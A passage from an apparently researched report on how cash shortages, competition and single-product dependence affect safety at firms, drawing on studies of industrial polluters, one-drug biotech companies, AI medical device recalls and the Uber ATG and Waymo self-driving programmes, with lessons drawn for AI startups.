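The recovery is hard to explain if the companies had simply been badly run all along. Ohlrogge also considered lower output, supervision by a judge and changes in enforcement, and concluded that none was the main cause. That leaves two likely causes. Owners with almost nothing left in the company had little to lose from a fine, as Shavell's model predicts. Companies may also have been unable to pay for the staff and equipment they needed to stay within their limits.

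Cutting back on compliance can save a lot of money. In a survey of 97 chemical plants that Ohlrogge cites, the average plant assigned 10% of its employees to wastewater, although the median was 3%. Managers may also expect to lose their jobs if the company files for bankruptcy, which would leave others to deal with a fine that arrives a year later. Regulators inspected the facilities in the study about once every 2.4 years, and the largest fine they could usually impose without going to court was about $300,000. Prosecutors could seek much larger penalties. Alpha Natural Resources, a coal company, agreed to pay $27.5 million in penalties and spend an estimated $200 million on its treatment systems about a year before it filed for bankruptcy.

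Bankruptcy eases both problems at once, which makes them hard to tell apart. The filing stops creditors from collecting old debts, and the company can borrow new money. One company in the study, Vanguard Natural Resources, asked the court for permission to borrow partly because it had to keep its operations safe and meet environmental rules. Creditors also often become the new owners, and they have more to lose from a large penalty than the old shareholders did.

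Before the companies filed for bankruptcy, violations rose most at those with the least capital and the least cash. After the filing, the companies that had been shortest of cash improved the most, but the link between low capital and improvement was not statistically significant. This gives some support to the view that lack of money was an important cause of the rise in violations, and not only that the owners had nothing to lose.

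Ohlrogge's main sample contains only companies that ended up in bankruptcy, so it leaves out those that got into financial trouble and recovered. A separate comparison partly addresses this limitation by showing that companies with low-rated "junk" debt violated their permits more often than other companies, even if they never went bankrupt.

Regulation can weaken the effect. Ohlrogge describes a 1989 study of nuclear power plants that found no increase in safety violations as the owners' credit ratings fell. The law required those plants to carry a lot of insurance, priced according to their risk. When Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds or buy insurance, producers either improved their environmental record or went out of business, and safer companies took over the production.

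The law can also make companies less careful. After a Supreme Court ruling made it harder for environmental regulators to pursue the parent of an insolvent subsidiary, the environmental performance of the affected firms got worse. A subsidiary may therefore be careless even if its parent company is rich.

### Falling behind in a race

These companies were short of money, but a company can also take risks because it is losing to a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han studied this second pressure in a race experiment. Their evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it came from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions after both preregistered hypotheses had failed.

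In the analysis that controlled most fully for earlier play, each extra step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was somewhat smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). These estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position mattered equally in every situation, also gave a weak estimate in that direction.

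The opponent's last move predicted a player's next choice more reliably. In the fullest version of the analysis, if a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were more than 80% higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is an association, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

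The rules of the game could also explain why players who were behind took risks. The setback could hit only players who won or tied, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without worrying about it, much as a company with no assets can ignore a lawsuit. Even a stronger result would not have shown whether these players took risks because they were afraid of falling behind or because they had nothing at stake.

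### What carries over to AI startups

Most companies in the field studies had sales and debts, as well as safety routines they could cut back. A typical AI startup has little income and few loans, so the findings about cash apply to it better than those about debt. The evidence from Cohn and Wardlaw's three events and from Ohlrogge's companies suggests that firms take less care when money runs short and more again when it returns. Evans and Gilpatric's model implies the same pattern for a startup before and after a funding round.

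Debt gives shareholders a further reason to take risks, because lenders would bear part of any loss. Founders of a startup without loans may be in a similar position, because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before the founders if the company is sold cheaply. Founders who would get nothing from such a sale have little to lose by launching early, while their investors might prefer to sell.

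Bankruptcy protection is also less useful to a startup. It helps a company with a working business and too much debt, but a startup with no income and no loans has few payments to suspend and little to offer a new lender, so it is more likely to close or sell itself. A new funding round or a sale to a richer company would be the closest match to the recovery that Ohlrogge observed. Facilities in that study improved under new owners, which suggests that a sale could lead to more careful testing. But those buyers took over plants with known equipment and legal limits, while the buyer of an AI startup may have to work out what to test.

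A company can only cut safety practices it already has. If a pulp mill stops maintaining its filters, its records show the decline. A startup that has been short of money since its first day may never have set up a proper testing programme, so there would be no earlier standard to compare its current practices with.

Madsen's results are a reason to look at funding milestones as well as the date the cash runs out. A startup that is a week away from the launch that releases its next tranche of funding resembles an airline that has almost reached its target. Its founders and engineers may be more tempted to skip a test than they would be six months before the launch, even if the company has plenty of cash at both times. They could skip it without ever deciding to put money ahead of safety.

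It is hard to predict how much being close to bankruptcy affects safety at an AI company. Airlines, nuclear plants and factories operate under safety rules that limit how far they can cut safety measures. A startup that releases a chatbot usually needs no permit or compulsory insurance, so it has more freedom to shorten its tests. However, its customers, unlike a factory's neighbours, can leave if the product is obviously bad.

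None of the field studies compares single-product firms with diversified ones. They show that companies short of money tend to cause more harm, and that on average the survival motive was not strong enough to prevent it. They provide little evidence about single-product firms with plenty of cash. One-product drug developers are a closer comparison, because many of them live on investors' money for years while a regulator decides whether they may sell anything.

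## One-drug companies and makers of AI medical devices

One-drug companies have to test their product in stages and often publish the results, so researchers can see which companies continued development after a disappointing trial.

In the United States, a new drug goes through three phases of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large companies of about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

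### Which companies gave up on weak drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with annual revenue of $30 million or less as early-stage and the rest as mature. The early-stage companies had no drug on the market and typically one or two in development.

Early-stage companies moved 61% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, while mature companies moved 45%. But on average, tumours shrank in only 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. Among drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

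Mature companies were also more willing to stop developing a drug. By the end of the study, they had dropped or stopped reporting any work on 43% of their drugs, compared with 25% for early-stage companies.

Guedj and Scharfstein then divided the early-stage companies into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, low cash | Early-stage, high cash |
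|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three more years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Early-stage companies with more cash pushed drugs forward most often, while those with the least cash behaved much like mature companies. This is evidence against desperation as the motive, since desperation should have led the companies with the least cash to push the most drugs forward. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were protecting their only viable project.

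In their model, *p* is the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, *X* is the value of the drug if it does, *I* is the cost of the trial and *A* is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. The owners gain from continuing if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But managers may also get a private benefit, *b*, from continuing, because they might lose their jobs if the project ended, or find that their expertise was worth little elsewhere. They will therefore continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

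Suppose a successful trial would make the drug worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $5 million. The owners should continue only if the chance of success is at least 15%. If continuing the project is itself worth $10 million to the managers, they will continue even if the chance is only 10%. The term *b* can also stand for overconfidence, in which case the managers sincerely believe they are doing what is best for the owners.

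Managers of a drug company with enough cash can act on their own judgement. If they need more money, they have to persuade outside investors, who do not share the managers' private benefit and may refuse to fund a weak drug. A shortage of money made factories and airlines less safe, but it seems to have stopped some bad drug projects. Ample cash could therefore let an AI startup do more testing, but also make it easier for its managers to ignore the results.

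The evidence about cash has limits. Some companies may have had more cash because they had already planned a Phase II trial and had just raised money for it. The Phase III comparison also covers very few drugs. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that did not depend on the two-year and three-year limits, early-stage companies with more cash still moved to Phase II much faster than those with less. But the two groups then moved to Phase III at similar rates, both less than half the rate of mature companies.

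### Choosing between projects

Economists call the way a company divides money among its own projects an *internal capital market*. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) describes a headquarters that can move money from one project to a better one, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank lending to separate companies cannot do this.

Guedj and Scharfstein apply the idea to drug companies. The head of a drug project at a mature company may be as attached to it as a startup's founder is to theirs, but more senior managers decide which projects continue. Those managers have little reason to favour any particular drug, and they can keep their jobs and budgets by moving the money to another drug. A founder with one drug can only continue, close the company or start again.

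Diversified firms do not always choose well, though. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, model division heads who compete for influence instead of working for the company. To discourage this, headquarters gives some of them larger budgets, so strong divisions can end up subsidising weak ones. A diversified firm might keep funding a poor AI product for years this way. Even in Stein's more favourable model, headquarters may sometimes do better with a small, focused set of projects.

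Outside investors could do the same job for a startup by funding it one stage at a time, in tranches. Li argues in *Agency Problem in Learning* that staged funding can make the problem worse. A large drug company pays for trials out of its profits and considers all of a drug's future costs, while a biotech startup considers mainly the next payment and so is more willing to continue developing a drug after fairly bad news.

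Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that business partners restrained early-stage companies either. Large drug companies often pay for part of a small company's trials in return for the right to sell the drug, and 62.5% of the early-stage companies' drugs had an alliance of this kind. Those drugs were about as likely to move forward as the rest. The study left out 65 drugs that belonged to private companies, partly because venture capital would have complicated the analysis. Venture investors might refuse to fund a weak drug, or they might want it in a later trial so that they could take the company public. Most AI startups are private, so this omission limits what the study can show about them.

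### Other explanations for the difference

The prospect of more valuable drugs does not seem to explain why early-stage companies accepted worse odds. When Guedj and Scharfstein accounted for the size of each drug's market and how new its mechanism was, the difference between early-stage and mature companies hardly changed. The drugs that early-stage companies launched also sold less, averaging about $13 million in their first year, compared with $100 million for those of mature companies. But early-stage companies launched only seven drugs, too few to rule out that they were aiming for rare, very large successes.

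The study's limited length explains part of the gap in results. When it ended, 23% of all the early-stage companies' drugs were in Phase III, awaiting approval or on sale, close to the mature companies' 27%. A Phase III trial cost more than twice the median early-stage company's cash, so some of these companies may have needed extra time to raise money or find a partner. The mature companies still had many more drugs on the market.

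Experience might matter too. In *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D*, Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2003) analysed trials by more than 900 companies between 1988 and 2000. They estimated that a drug from a company with no other drugs had a 93% chance of passing Phase I and a 63% chance of passing Phase II. The Phase II figure was 80% for a company that had worked on 100 drugs. They suggest that companies learn how to run complicated trials, while Phase I is simple enough for inexperienced companies.

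Guedj and Scharfstein think small companies' failures in Phase II may instead come from moving poor drugs into that phase. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a drug gets through a phase only if its results are good enough and the company wants to continue. A one-drug company's 93% success rate in Phase I could partly reflect its reluctance to stop. Inexperience alone would not explain why early-stage companies with more cash moved more drugs into Phase II.

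Some of the findings of Danzon and colleagues also favour small or specialised companies. In one analysis, companies that concentrated on fewer types of disease did better in Phase II. Companies that took a larger share of their laboratory compounds into human trials had more success in later phases, whereas one would expect less success if they were simply less strict. The benefits of both experience and focus in Phase II disappeared once the researchers accounted separately for each of the 22 largest companies, so something particular to those companies may explain the apparent advantage of experience.

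In *A Breath of Fresh Air*, Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) tried to separate the quality of a company's drugs from its willingness to test weak ones. A company might put few drugs into human trials because it has high standards or because most of its drugs are poor. They studied 3,311 US projects that entered laboratory and animal testing between 1980 and 1994, and estimated the lowest chance of approval at which each type of company would begin human trials.

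Biotech companies founded since 1988 appeared to have lower standards for starting human trials than established drug companies. They would begin trials if a drug had an estimated 3% chance of approval, while established companies required 13% and biotech companies founded before 1988 required 11%. The younger companies still took a smaller share of their projects into human trials (30%, compared with 57% at established companies) because their drugs were worse on average.

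This supports Guedj and Scharfstein's view that young companies continue with weaker drugs, but it also means that some of the poor results came from having weaker drugs to begin with. The evidence on standards is not strong, because the difference between younger and older biotech companies was only marginally significant and the younger companies' record has several possible explanations. Arora and colleagues suggest that their managers might have had bad incentives, taken more risk or been unable to judge a drug's prospects, or that regulators might have been harder to satisfy about biotechnology products.

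Arora and colleagues also found that the number of projects a company had made little difference to its standards once they accounted for the type of company. This is evidence against the idea that dependence on one drug causes the reluctance to stop. However, their estimate describes the effect of adding about 46 projects to a company of any size. Adding a second drug to a company that has only one could matter much more.

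Managers with several projects can also become attached to one of them. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, examined more than 10,000 drug trial projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. They compared the planned and actual end dates of each trial phase and found that companies were less likely to drop a drug after an unexpected delay. The chance that a company would end a project averaged 31%, and a delay one standard deviation longer reduced it by four percentage points.

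Companies stuck with delayed drugs even though delays were unrelated to independent measures of quality, and the result held for delays caused by crowded trial sites. Neither a lack of other drugs nor a lack of money explained it. The effect was twice as strong if the same chief executive had been in charge from the start of the phase to the end, and it was also stronger if the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. A diversified AI company may therefore find it hard to abandon a product that its chief executive started, even if it could easily survive without it.

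### A weak drug can still be safe

Guedj and Scharfstein measured whether drugs shrank tumours and whether companies continued with them. They did not measure whether companies hid side effects or ran careless trials, so their findings don't show that one-drug companies neglected safety. The difference between early-stage and mature companies remained the same when they accounted for toxic reactions in Phase I.

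A company's persistence may still harm patients, because they can suffer side effects from a drug that has little chance of helping them. Guenzel and Liu also looked for harm after approval. Drugs that reached the market because a delay had made their companies more committed were linked to slightly more harmful side effects, but the increase was not statistically significant. The same commitment brought more drugs to market for diseases with few existing treatments.

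A drug company that refuses to give up on its only drug has to run another, larger trial before it can sell anything. A chatbot developer can usually release its product instead, so the same reluctance could lead to an early launch. Guedj and Scharfstein note that reasonable people often disagree about what a trial's results mean, and managers with only one product have a reason to prefer the hopeful interpretation. Managers of an AI company might interpret an ambiguous safety test the same way.

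### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market with much less testing than drugs do. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the usual route, 510(k), requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the device on patients first.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI medical devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Most of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

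Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on past patient data or new patients, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who led the study, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are "not required, and so people don't do it".

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. After adjustment for validation, specialty and clearance period, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those of private companies, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing these companies to launch sooner, and call for more research.

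The best support for that suggestion comes from the smaller publicly traded companies. About 97% of their recalls involved devices without clinical validation, compared with 78% at established publicly traded companies and 40% at private ones. But these figures cover only recalled devices, so they do not show how often each kind of company skipped validation overall. A few devices with many recalls could also strongly affect the percentages.

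Company size and the number of units in use could explain the main result at least as well. A device used in a thousand hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than a device used in ten, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for either factor. They also counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault in a family of related scanners could add several recalls to a large company's total.

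A company's willingness to recall a device matters too, as it did in the research on debt and consumer-product recalls. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) notes that makers begin most recalls voluntarily. A large company may have more staff looking for faults and may more easily afford a recall.

In a follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Publicly traded companies probably sell more scanners and other machines, which could account for some of their extra recalls. Ren and colleagues did not compare publicly traded companies with private ones, so their study does not show how many of the extra recalls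 are due to hardware.

Their evidence on clinical testing is also weaker than that of Lee and colleagues. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller after adjustment for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

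Neither study recorded whether a device was its maker's only product. Many of the private makers are probably startups with one device, while the established publicly traded companies are more likely to sell many. If so, the companies that depended most on a single product had fewer recalls. They may have been more careful, but they may also have sold fewer devices or been slower to withdraw the only one they had.

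## Self-driving units inside larger companies: Uber and Waymo

Investigators and journalists documented both what the ride-hailing company Uber did and the pressures inside it. Records of drug trials and device recalls show little about such pressures. Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an ATG test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. ATG was one of six divisions at Uber, which survived the crash and later gave up on building its own self-driving car. Waymo also had a parent with other businesses, but it tested for longer and was far ahead of ATG at the time.

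### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo SUV with ATG's own sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

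| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
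| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where Herzberg had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked across the road. ATG, whose cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for people who did.

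The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but ATG had designed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when this pause began. ATG told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

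ATG had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during self-driving tests, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

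That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included ATG's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

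### How ATG managed safety

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded problems on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet. It told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified recording and that the change let it run more test cars. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times report cited in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

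People are bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they tend to get worse as the system improves. ATG had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones; it dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times.

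Uber's ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who was responsible for running the test cars, was also in charge of safety, so in practice nobody independent of operations decided whether the cars were safe enough to run.

Uber also faced no strict outside check in Arizona, where companies did not have to apply for permission to test a self-driving car. In San Francisco, by contrast, regulators quickly stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in December 2016, as Morris recounts.

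### The pressure to show progress

Uber's leaders did not always agree on how much the company needed self-driving cars. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and then chief executive, told Carson in a 2016 interview, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, that if a rival launched a cheaper or better self-driving service first, "Uber is no longer a thing". If he was right, the company's survival depended on a product it did not yet have, even though nearly all its revenue came from elsewhere.

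Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, considered closing the self-driving operation before deciding that it was important to Uber's future, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The operation was expensive for a company that was losing money. According to Carrier Management (2019), Uber's research spending on self-driving cars and other experimental projects rose from $230 million in 2016 to $457 million in 2018.

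ATG's Arizona team was preparing for a planned visit from Khosrowshahi in April 2018 and hoped to give him a ride in which no human had to intervene. Uber also planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

Later that year, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and read internal documents. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They argued that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous and that the operator would already have reacted to a real hazard. A few weeks later, they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

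Some employees thought that ATG's leaders wanted a smooth ride to convince Khosrowshahi that the car was further along than it was. Others blamed poor communication between teams. The timing is suspicious, but the engineers' explanation is close to what ATG later told the NTSB. The change served both purposes, because fewer false alarms would have made the ride smoother.

The evidence about what managers stood to lose is clearer. Employees told Business Insider that ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close the unit, ending jobs that paid directors about $1 million a year. Some staff could also earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, although Uber said these had covered only a few people and had ended. Guedj and Scharfstein's model of one-drug companies fits these managers well because, like managers at those companies, they had only one project to protect.

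Warnings had reached senior managers before the crash. A couple of days before Herzberg's death, one of the lead safety drivers emailed ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, a long list of complaints about how the company ran the driver programme, chiefly that drivers had to work alone. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email in which another employee, Robbie Miller, warned top management about frequent accidents. Meyhofer had little time to respond to the safety driver's email, but the concern about single operators was months old, and ATG had not reversed its decision to use them despite the risk to Uber's wider reputation.

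### What Uber changed, and why it sold the unit

ATG stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash and did not resume for nine months. The pause was not entirely voluntary, because Arizona suspended ATG's permission to test there eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber's other businesses and its investors kept ATG operating during the pause.

When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The company had removed the one-second pause, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. In ATG's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

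ATG also created a safety department and made its safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. But the pressure to show results remained. Employees told Business Insider that most of the same leaders had stayed, and that senior staff were told at a September 2018 meeting, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019."

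Uber's need for self-driving cars was starting to look less urgent. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that Uber, as it prepared to go public, told investors it expected to keep relying on human drivers for a long time. Uber also shared the cost with Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund, which invested $1 billion in ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), a law firm that represented Toyota.

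The new money gave ATG its own funds to spend. Tech Brew (2020) reported that ATG was spending around $500 million a year and would run out of cash by the end of 2021. Its technology was still poor. In 2020, one of its managers warned Khosrowshahi in an email that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". Efrati, who saw the email, reported that after five years and about $2.5 billion in spending, the car could not go more than half a mile without a problem.

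Uber sold ATG that December to Aurora, a startup that later put driverless trucks on the road. The deal valued ATG at $4 billion, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received 26% of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). Selling the project that Kalanick had called essential was an expensive disappointment for Uber, but its ride-hailing business continued.

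### Waymo's long period of testing

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and the project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet, in 2016. It spent most of its first decade testing with people behind the wheel. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of 2024. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the company's usual expansion process as a series of steps that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Few startups could afford a staged rollout on this scale.

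By 2017 Waymo had a large technical lead over Uber. 12News, citing the New York Times, reports that ATG's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles in tests on California roads. The comparison is rough because the companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

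Waymo now says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For such comparisons, Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, then compares that rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same cities.

The human crash rate is hard to estimate because some streets are more dangerous than others and many minor crashes go unreported. Serious crashes are better recorded but rare, so a few more or fewer could change Waymo's figure noticeably. Waymo also has an obvious interest in the result. Even so, the estimate of the human rate would have to be badly wrong to erase a 95% difference. A bigger limitation is that crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, the subject of most recent complaints about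 Waymo.

### School buses, a child and closed freeway lanes

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November, and it filed a recall in December.

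The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars after finding that most of the cases it had identified came after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was adequate, and a larger fleet will meet more buses, but Waymo evidently had not solved the problem when it said the update was complete.

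In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Federal officials opened an investigation, according to a headline in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). One collision is not enough evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers around schools.

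Waymo has also had repeated trouble on freeways. In May 2026 it paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. After it resumed, its cars drove into closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Three more incidents followed on 9 November. Rivers reports that, according to Waymo, none of them caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, noting that cars had entered a construction zone despite earlier corrective measures.

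Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Later in November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

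Waymo's response in the other states was cautious, since California's order did not require it. Waymo could also afford it, because it could continue its service on ordinary streets while it worked on the problem. But Waymo had already paused once for construction zones and had plenty of money to wait longer before it resumed, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for the October and November incidents.

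### Whether outside investors changed the pace

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) repeats an earlier report that Alphabet would provide $13 billion of that. If so, outside investors supplied less than a fifth of the money, and Alphabet remained the majority owner.

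Waymo has grown much faster since the deal. Sri (2026) reports that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US cities around the time of the deal. By November it was operating in 13 areas by one count and 15 by another. Waymo took more than five years from its first public driverless rides to reach six cities, then about nine months to add at least seven more. According to PhocusWire, its two chief executives had said the money would let the company move with "unprecedented velocity" while keeping its safety standards.

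The $16 billion Waymo raised probably made faster growth easier, but there is little evidence that outside investors demanded it. Waymo already had outside shareholders, having raised $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026). Companies also tend to expand faster once a technology works, whoever funds them. Investors who bought in at nearly three times the 2024 valuation presumably expect a lot of growth, but Alphabet has enough control to refuse demands for it. Waymo did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the money depended on opening new cities, as Cruise's funding depended on a driverless launch.

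### Wealth, a technical lead or the lesson of Tempe

Waymo's long testing programme and its technical lead over Uber both predated the death in Tempe, so the death cannot explain why Waymo was ahead in 2018. The crash led ATG to bring back the second operator and create a safety department. Its effect on other companies is less clear. Waymo and General Motors, which owned Cruise, continued their road tests after Herzberg's death, and Cruise had a serious crash in 2023.

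Waymo's technical lead is a better explanation. A company that is ahead can spend another year testing, which a company that is behind may feel it has no time to do. Kalanick had described the race in those terms from the beginning. ATG's weaker software also made each mile of testing more dangerous, so ATG needed more precautions than Waymo while it was removing some. But Waymo's lead came partly from its parent's money, because Google had started work six years before Uber set up ATG.

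The parent's wealth matters less than it might seem. ATG was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and several of the precautions it lacked, such as hiring a safety manager and reviewing more of the recordings it was already making, would have cost little by comparison. ATG moved to one operator per car to run more cars, which suggests that it was short of time more than money.

ATG was short of time partly because its managers did not trust Uber to keep funding it. Alphabet had supported its self-driving project for nine years by then, while Uber's new chief executive had recently considered closing ATG. ATG's managers were therefore in much the same position as startup founders who are about to run out of money. On this reading, the Tempe case supports the view that dependence on one product weakens caution, although only ATG's managers, not Uber as a whole, depended on the product.

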